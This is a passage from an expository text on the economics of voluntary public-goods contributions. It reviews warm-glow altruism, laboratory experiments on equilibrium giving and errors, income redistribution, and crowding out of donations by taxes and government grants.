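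Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium*, give an example with two countries that cut pollution at different costs. The Nash payoffs are 1.50 and 1.80. If each country imagines both countries' cuts scaling by the same factor, the payoffs are 2.19 and 1.83, but if each imagines their spending scaling that way, both get 2.03. The Nash outcome is the same whether cuts are measured in tonnes or in money, because each country considers changing only its own cut. But raising both countries' cuts by a tenth raises their spending by different proportions. With the cost $g^2/8$, it doesn't matter whether people imagine scaling hours or costs, since doubling everyone's hours multiplies everyone's cost by four.

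Sugden proposed a different rule in 1984, based on reciprocity. If the others give at least what a person thinks they should, that person must give a similar amount. According to Faias and colleagues, the outcome is efficient if everyone agrees on what to expect of each other, and otherwise the total is too low. A person following this rule again needs to know what the others have given.

### Enjoying the act of giving

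A household may put money in its envelope partly because giving feels good, or because it would feel guilty if it didn't. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, calls this motive a "warm glow". The payoff becomes $u_i(x_i, G, g_i)$, with the participant's own gift appearing a second time. The first-order condition gains a term:

$$\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial G} + \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial g_i} = \frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_i}.$$

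This changes what people want but leaves the Nash assumption alone. Since $x_i$ is $w_i - g_i$, the condition still involves only $g_i$ and $G$, so one can solve it for a replacement function. Suppose the payoff is $x_i \times (G + g_i)$, so that a unit counts twice for the person who gives it. The condition is $2(w_i - g_i) = G + g_i$, and

$$r_i(G) = \max\left\{\frac{2w_i - G}{3},\; 0\right\}.$$

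This falls as $G$ rises, so there is again exactly one equilibrium. If participants 1 and 2 both enjoy giving, the equation is $(20 - G)/3 + (16 - G)/3 = G$, and the total is 7.2 instead of 6. Participant 3 gives nothing in any of the cases below, which compare the original incomes with those after participant 1 hands one unit to participant 2:

| Who enjoys giving | Incomes of participants 1 and 2 | Gifts | Total |
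|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 and 8 | 4 and 2 | 6 |
| Neither | 9 and 9 | 3 and 3 | 6 |
| Participant 1 | 10 and 8 | 4.57 and 1.71 | 6.29 |
| Participant 1 | 9 and 9 | 3.86 and 2.57 | 6.43 |
| Both | 10 and 8 | 4.27 and 2.93 | 7.2 |
| Both | 9 and 9 | 3.6 and 3.6 | 7.2 |

When only participant 1 enjoys giving, the transfer to participant 2 raises the total. Participant 1 is reluctant to give less, and participant 2, who cares only about the road, would contribute the whole extra unit if the total didn't change. Andreoni shows more generally that the total rises when income moves from less altruistic to more altruistic people, where the most altruistic care only about the total. When both enjoy giving equally, the total stays the same, but the transfer still isn't fully neutral because participant 1's private consumption falls by a third of a unit and participant 2's rises by the same amount.

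Crowding out is also incomplete when people enjoy giving. If the council taxes participants 1 and 2 one unit each and puts the 2 units into the road, people who care only about the total cut their combined gifts by 2. If both enjoy giving, they cut them by only 1.6, because the council's payment doesn't give them the same satisfaction as their own gifts, and the total rises from 7.2 to 7.6.

A warm glow can also explain why many people give to large charities, which Andreoni thought the original model couldn't do. If a hundred people each have an income of 8 and the payoff is $\ln x_i + \ln G + 0.1 \ln g_i$, each gives 0.79, for a total of 79. Without the warm-glow term, each gives 0.08 and the total is 7.9. As the group grows, each gift falls toward 0.73 rather than zero. This limit depends on the strength of the warm glow, which Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found to be weak in their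 experiment.

In such a group, not seeing the others' contributions matters less. If one of the hundred people expects a total of 158 instead of 79, their best contribution falls only from 0.79 to 0.76.

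## Do people contribute what the theory predicts?

In the linear game, where giving nothing is best whatever the others do, people usually begin by giving about half of what they have. Menietti and colleagues describe a typical case in which 40 participants played 11 rounds, in new groups of four each round. Each had 8 dollars per round, and the experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally. In the first round, the average gift was close to 4 dollars and only 20 percent of participants gave nothing. By the last round, 70 percent gave nothing.

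People may have become less generous over the rounds or made fewer mistakes, and the two look the same in the linear game. Some giving persists even after 60 rounds, according to the survey *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2008), but this might just be leftover noise. Experimenters therefore began to use curved payoffs that put the equilibrium between giving nothing and giving everything, so mistakes can go in both directions.

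### Equilibria between nothing and everything

In Keser's experiment (*Voluntary contributions to a public good when partial contribution is a dominant strategy*, 1996), groups of four stayed together for 25 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round and earned the most by contributing 7, whatever the others did. Players contributed exactly 7 only 27 percent of the time.

It cost them very little to miss. Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger used a payoff of the same kind in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*,

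$$u_i = 41x_i - x_i^2 + 15G,$$

where $x_i$ is the number of tokens a player keeps. If all four players start with 20 tokens and give 7, each earns 784 points. A player who gives 9 instead loses 4 points and brings each of the others 30, so a little generosity is almost free, and so is a little carelessness.

Sefton and Steinberg (1996), in *Reward structures in public good experiments*, compared two payoffs with the same equilibrium gift, a quarter of the endowment. With one of them, this gift was a dominant strategy. With the other, only the total mattered, and the players could reach the equilibrium total through many different splits. Groups of four, reshuffled every round, played 10 rounds. Isaac and Walker (1998), in *Nash as an Organizing Principle in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, used the second kind of payoff and moved the symmetric equilibrium, in which everyone gives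 the same, from a fifth of the endowment to a half and then four fifths. Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2001), in *Strength of the Social Dilemma in a Public Goods Experiment*, varied the equilibrium in Keser's design. Menietti and colleagues give the rates at which players chose the equilibrium gift:

| Experiment | Does the best gift depend on the others? | Equilibrium gift, % of endowment | Choices exactly at equilibrium |
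|---|---|---|---|
| Keser | No | 35 | 27% |
| Willinger and Ziegelmeyer | No | 35, 50, 65, 80 | 17%, 24%, 30%, 40% |
| Sefton and Steinberg | No | 25 | 18% |
| Sefton and Steinberg | Yes | 25 | 12% |
| Isaac and Walker | Yes | 19, 50, 80 | 12%, 14%, 20% |

The low rates in the last two rows are weaker evidence against the theory than they look. If each of five players wants a total of 100, the symmetric equilibrium gift is 20. But a player who expects the other four to give 85 in total should give 15, and that best response still counts as a miss.

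Group totals are a stronger test of the theory than individual contributions, because the equilibrium fixes the total but not how players split it. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, describe an experiment by Laury, Walker and Williams in which each player had 125 tokens and the equilibrium total was 100 for a group of any size. Groups of five gave 217 on average, and groups of ten gave 306.

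### Confusion or generosity?

Menietti and colleagues were struck by how little the average gift depended on the equilibrium. People gave around half their endowment on average in experiments with different equilibria: 35 percent of the endowment in Keser's, 25 percent in Sefton and Steinberg's, and 20 or 50 percent in Isaac and Walker's. A player who doesn't understand the payoffs and picks a number at random also gives half the endowment on average.

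Keser had argued that mistakes couldn't explain the excess in her experiment, because errors in both directions should cancel out. Anderson and colleagues disagreed. When the best gift is 7 out of 20 tokens, a player can give at most 7 too few but up to 13 too many. In their model, players choose each gift $g$ with a probability that rises with its expected payoff $\pi(g)$:

$$P(g) \propto e^{\pi(g)/\mu}.$$

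The parameter $\mu$ measures how error-prone people are. If it is close to zero, they almost always choose the best response, and if it is very large, they choose almost at random. Players account for one another's errors in their expectations. Anderson and colleagues prove that the average gift then lies between the symmetric equilibrium gift and half the endowment. In Keser's last five rounds, the average gift was 8.9, between the equilibrium gift of 7 and half the endowment, 10.

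But errors of this kind can't fully explain the excess giving in Keser's game. If all players were equally error-prone, and enough so to raise the average to nearly 9, only about 6 percent of choices would be exactly 7. Over the whole session, 27 percent were. Some players had evidently found the best gift, while others gave much more, by mistake or on purpose.

An equilibrium above half the endowment helps to separate generosity from error, because generosity should push contributions above the equilibrium while errors pull them below it. Isaac and Walker's groups gave less than the equilibrium when it was four fifths of the endowment, more when it was a fifth, and about the equilibrium amount when it was half. Altruism alone can't explain the shortfall. Willinger and Ziegelmeyer found that the average contribution rose with the equilibrium, and that players gave significantly too much only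 when the equilibrium was low. A model with both altruism and errors fitted their data well.

The speed of decisions also suggests confusion. Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund, as summarised by Menietti and colleagues, ran one game with an equilibrium below the midpoint of the contribution range and another with an equilibrium above it. People who decided quickly gave more than slow deciders in the first game and less in the second. The quick deciders' gifts averaged about the middle of the range in both games. From the first game alone, an experimenter could have concluded that generosity is instinctive.

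Andreoni, in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to separate kindness from confusion by paying players according to how their earnings ranked in the group. A contribution that makes the others richer then lowers the contributor's rank. Anderson and colleagues report that contributions fell sharply. Andreoni attributed the drop to the loss of kindness as a motive, and the remaining contributions to confusion. Anderson and colleagues point out that ranking changes the whole game, so the remaining contributions may not measure how many errors people make in the ordinary game.

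*Private costs and public benefits* (Goeree, Holt and Laury, 2002) provides better evidence of generosity. The experiment separated what a gift costs the giver from what it brings to others. Thirty-two students each played ten games without learning any results in between. In each game, a student had 25 tokens and earned 5 cents for every token kept. A token put in the pool returned 2 or 4 cents to the giver and between 2 and 12 cents to each other member of the group.

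| Group size | Return to the giver | Return to each other member | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 cents | 2 cents | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4 cents | 12 cents | 14.5 |
| 4 | 4 cents | 2 cents | 10.7 |
| 4 | 4 cents | 6 cents | 14.3 |
| 4 | 2 cents | 6 cents | 10.5 |

In all ten games, students would have earned the most by keeping everything. Yet they gave more when each token was worth more to others and when more people benefited. Neither careless choices nor a warm glow that depends only on the amount given would produce this pattern. Students also gave less when giving cost them more, as the last two rows show. Goeree and colleagues conclude that both altruism and noise were at work.

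Anderson and colleagues reached a similar view from older experiments with linear payoffs. They estimated that players valued a dollar earned by someone else at about 7 cents of their own, and they found no significant warm glow. When each token returned 0.3 to every member, average gifts rose from 6 percent of the endowment in groups of four to 23 percent in groups of ten and 58 percent in groups of forty. A gift helps more people in a larger group, though the free-rider problem should also get worse there. With a return of 0.75, group size made no such difference, and their model doesn't explain why.

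### Payoffs that are easier to read

Menietti and colleagues suspected that the curved payoffs themselves confused players. They pooled data from seven treatments that instead used the stepped costs described earlier, all with a dominant strategy and new groups every round. Players had 10 units to divide in six of the treatments and 12 in the seventh.

| Group size | Equilibrium gift | Average gift | Choices at equilibrium, all rounds | First round | Last round |
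|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3.18 | 70% | 66% | 76% |
| 4 | 3 | 4.08 | 51% | 30% | 64% |
| 4 | 7 | 6.67 | 59% | 33% | 74% |

Here the average does follow the equilibrium, though in groups of four it still leans a little towards the middle, as the error model predicts. Where the equilibrium was 7, 24 percent of choices were below it, compared with only 1 percent where the equilibrium was 3. Players who gave less than the equilibrium of 7 lowered both their own payoff and everyone else's, so neither selfishness nor generosity explains their choice.

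In the groups of four, fewer than about a third of players chose the equilibrium gift at the start, and about twice as many did at the end. Many players therefore seem to have learned the best gift from experience instead of calculating it from the payoffs.

In all seven treatments, the best gift was the same whatever the others gave, so a player could choose it without thinking about them. These results therefore don't settle whether people can choose well when they can't see others' contributions. On the shared road, participant 1 also has to predict a total. The Groves–Ledyard experiment required such predictions, and most requests missed the equilibrium when the penalty was low.

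Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund had pairs play a contribution game. In some treatments, the public good had a fixed cost, like the culvert that two households could only afford together. When this cost was high, pairs who chose at the same time often failed to fund the good, but pairs funded it when one player gave first and the other could see the gift. When the cost was low, players who chose at the same time gave more than the equilibrium amount, and the excess disappeared when they took turns.

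### Unknown values and unknown returns

In *Altruism, reputation and noise in linear public goods experiments* (Palfrey and Prisbrey, 1996), 48 students in Barcelona played in groups of four and had 9 tokens each per round. Every round, the computer privately told each student what a kept token was worth to them, a whole number from 1 to 20 points. A token in the pool was worth 6 points to every group member in half of the rounds and 10 points in the other half.

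A self-interested player should contribute all 9 tokens when a kept token is worth less than a contributed one, and otherwise contribute nothing. Because the private values changed every round, Palfrey and Prisbrey could estimate the value at which each player switched between keeping and contributing. These switching points were centred on the self-interested one, with roughly as many players above it as below, and two thirds were within 3 points of it. Players made fewer errors as they gained experience.

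The average gift was 3.58 tokens. Selfish players who made no mistakes would have given an average of between 3.15 and 3.6, depending on what they did when the two values were equal. Palfrey and Prisbrey argue that earlier experimenters overestimated altruism because their games had no rounds in which a selfish player should give. When Palfrey and Prisbrey drop those rounds from their own data, giving in their experiment also looks generous.

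Their result doesn't show that people can find a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The payoff was linear, so players could choose their best contribution without considering what the others' values might be. The same limit applies to *Does Uncertainty Deter Provision of Public Goods?*, an experiment with repeated linear games in which players knew neither their own return from the pool nor anyone else's. Contributions matched those in games with a known return and declined over the rounds in a similar way. Isaac and Walker used a game in which a player's best contribution depends on what the others give, and varied whether players knew that everyone had the same payoffs. This made no significant difference, but players were so far from equilibrium with full information that it is hard to say what a difference would have meant.

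### Moving income between players

The theory predicts that moving income between contributors leaves the total unchanged. Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger tested this with 128 students in fixed groups of four. Each group had 80 tokens per round, split either equally (20 each) or unequally (15 each for two players and 25 each for the other two). Some groups switched from one split to the other after ten rounds, without warning.

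With the payoff above, everyone should keep 13 tokens and give the rest. A player whose income changes by 5 should therefore change their gift by 5. The groups' average totals before and after the switch didn't differ significantly, but individuals adjusted by less than predicted:

| Income before and after | Predicted change in the gift | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 15 | −5 | −4.53 |
| 20 to 25 | +5 | +2.53 |
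| 15 to 20 | +5 | +2.68 |
| 25 to 20 | −5 | −3.71 |

One suggestion is that players start from their previous contribution and stop adjusting too soon. Players with low incomes also gave significantly more than the predicted 2 tokens, while those with high incomes gave close to the predicted 12. Low-income players have far more room to err upwards than downwards, so their excess could again be partly error.

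The evidence that redistribution leaves totals unchanged is weaker than it sounds. The first two rows imply that totals fell by about 4 tokens, a tenth of what these groups gave, when incomes became unequal, and the last two imply a fall of about 2. With eight groups in each treatment, a test could easily miss changes of this size. The published abstract of *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision* also treats the difference between players who became richer and those who became poorer as insignificant.

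The game also leaves out the hard part of the theory, which is anticipating how others will adjust. Its players should keep 13 tokens whatever the others do, so the total stays the same if each of them changes their contribution by the full change in their income. On the shared road, participants 1 and 2 also have to anticipate each other's adjustments.

Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger describe an earlier experiment by Chan and colleagues that did include this interaction. Each of three players had the payoff $x + G + xG$, which gives the same best response as $x \times G$. Greater inequality led to a larger total, as it does in the running example, but the poor gave more than their equilibrium gifts and the rich gave less. Players could give only whole tokens, so there was more than one equilibrium, which made it harder for them to coordinate.

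### Taxes in the laboratory

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested whether a tax that goes into the pool displaces private gifts one for one. Players in groups of three had 7 tokens each and saw their payoffs in a table. They played 20 rounds and changed groups every four rounds. Without a tax, the equilibrium gift was 3 tokens. In the other treatment, a tax put 2 of each player's tokens into the pool, and the equilibrium gift fell to 1. Voluntary gifts should have fallen by 2, but they fell by less. Andreoni took this as evidence that people get some private benefit from giving.

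Errors could have the same effect. Players who chose at random would give 3.5 tokens on average without the tax. With it, they could add from 0 to 5 tokens and would add 2.5 on average. Their average gift would fall by 1 token, half the tax, even though they don't enjoy giving. Menietti and colleagues report that players made the equilibrium choice 34 percent of the time without the tax and 24 percent with it, so many choices could have been errors.

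Later experiments had mixed results. *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods* used two tax levels and a wider range of possible gifts, and accounted for the effects of the range's limits. Complete crowding out fitted the data in two of three comparisons, but not in the one most like Andreoni's. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis when Taxation Is Endogenous*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out.

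*An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) raised a different objection to Andreoni's design. Suppose players already care about one another when they arrive, and each wants to raise whichever is lower, their own earnings or the average earnings of the other two. Then everyone giving 3, 4 or 5 tokens is an equilibrium, with or without the tax. Depending on which equilibria the players reach, a tax could lower their gifts by 2 tokens, leave them unchanged or raise them by 2. In that case, incomplete crowding out doesn't show that people enjoy the act of giving.

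Bolton and Katok therefore removed the other contributors. In their experiment, one student decided alone how much money to pass to another. In one version, the donor began with 18 dollars and the recipient with 2, and in the other they began with 15 and 5, as if a tax had already moved 3 dollars from the donor to the recipient. A donor who cares only about how much each person ends up with, and who would give at least 3 dollars in the first version, should give exactly 3 dollars less in the second.

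Many donors did this. The most common gifts were nothing and the amount that left both students with 10 dollars, which was 8 in the first version and 5 in the second. But average gifts fell by less than the theory predicts, and Bolton and Katok conclude that crowding out was extensive but incomplete. Donors had nobody else's gift to predict, so the result reflects their preferences and not their skill at forecasting.

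### Government grants and real donations

Behaviour departs from the theory much more outside the laboratory. Bolton and Katok cite five field studies from 1978 to 1995, in which each extra dollar of government money displaced between 5 and 28 cents of private donations. The basic model predicts displacement of close to a dollar.

The model predicts that a large group of contributors will cut its gifts by almost the whole grant even when people outside the group pay for it, so the fact that many taxpayers never donate does little to defend the model.

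A warm glow can account for displacement like that measured in the field. In the earlier example of a hundred people with incomes of 8 and the payoff $\ln x_i + \ln G + 0.1 \ln g_i$, an extra unit from outsiders displaces about 0.08 units of the group's gifts, and a unit raised by taxing the contributors themselves displaces about 0.18. The warm-glow weight of 0.1 is only an illustration, but in a large group even a weak taste for giving is enough to keep displacement this small.

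Group size may partly explain why laboratory and field estimates differ. In a group of three, one player's token noticeably changes everybody's payoff, and a player who cares only about money has a reason to respond to the others. A donor to a national charity can hardly affect its budget, so they may give mostly for the pleasure of giving or out of a sense of duty. Laboratory players also see the tax in their instructions, whereas donors may not have heard of a grant to the charity they support.

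Field studies can mismeasure crowding out. After a flood, both the government and private donors give more to relief charities, which can hide crowding out or make it look as if grants attract donations. A charity that receives a large grant may also spend less on fundraising, so donations fall even though no donor has decided to give less because of the grant. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the tax and can hold everything else fixed.

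Neither kind of study measures what contributors expect others to give. An experimenter can ask players for their predictions and check whether their gifts are best responses to them, but this is rarely possible with donation records. The records look the same for someone who sends a charity 50 dollars every December out of habit and someone who gives only for the warm glow, because neither responds to grants.
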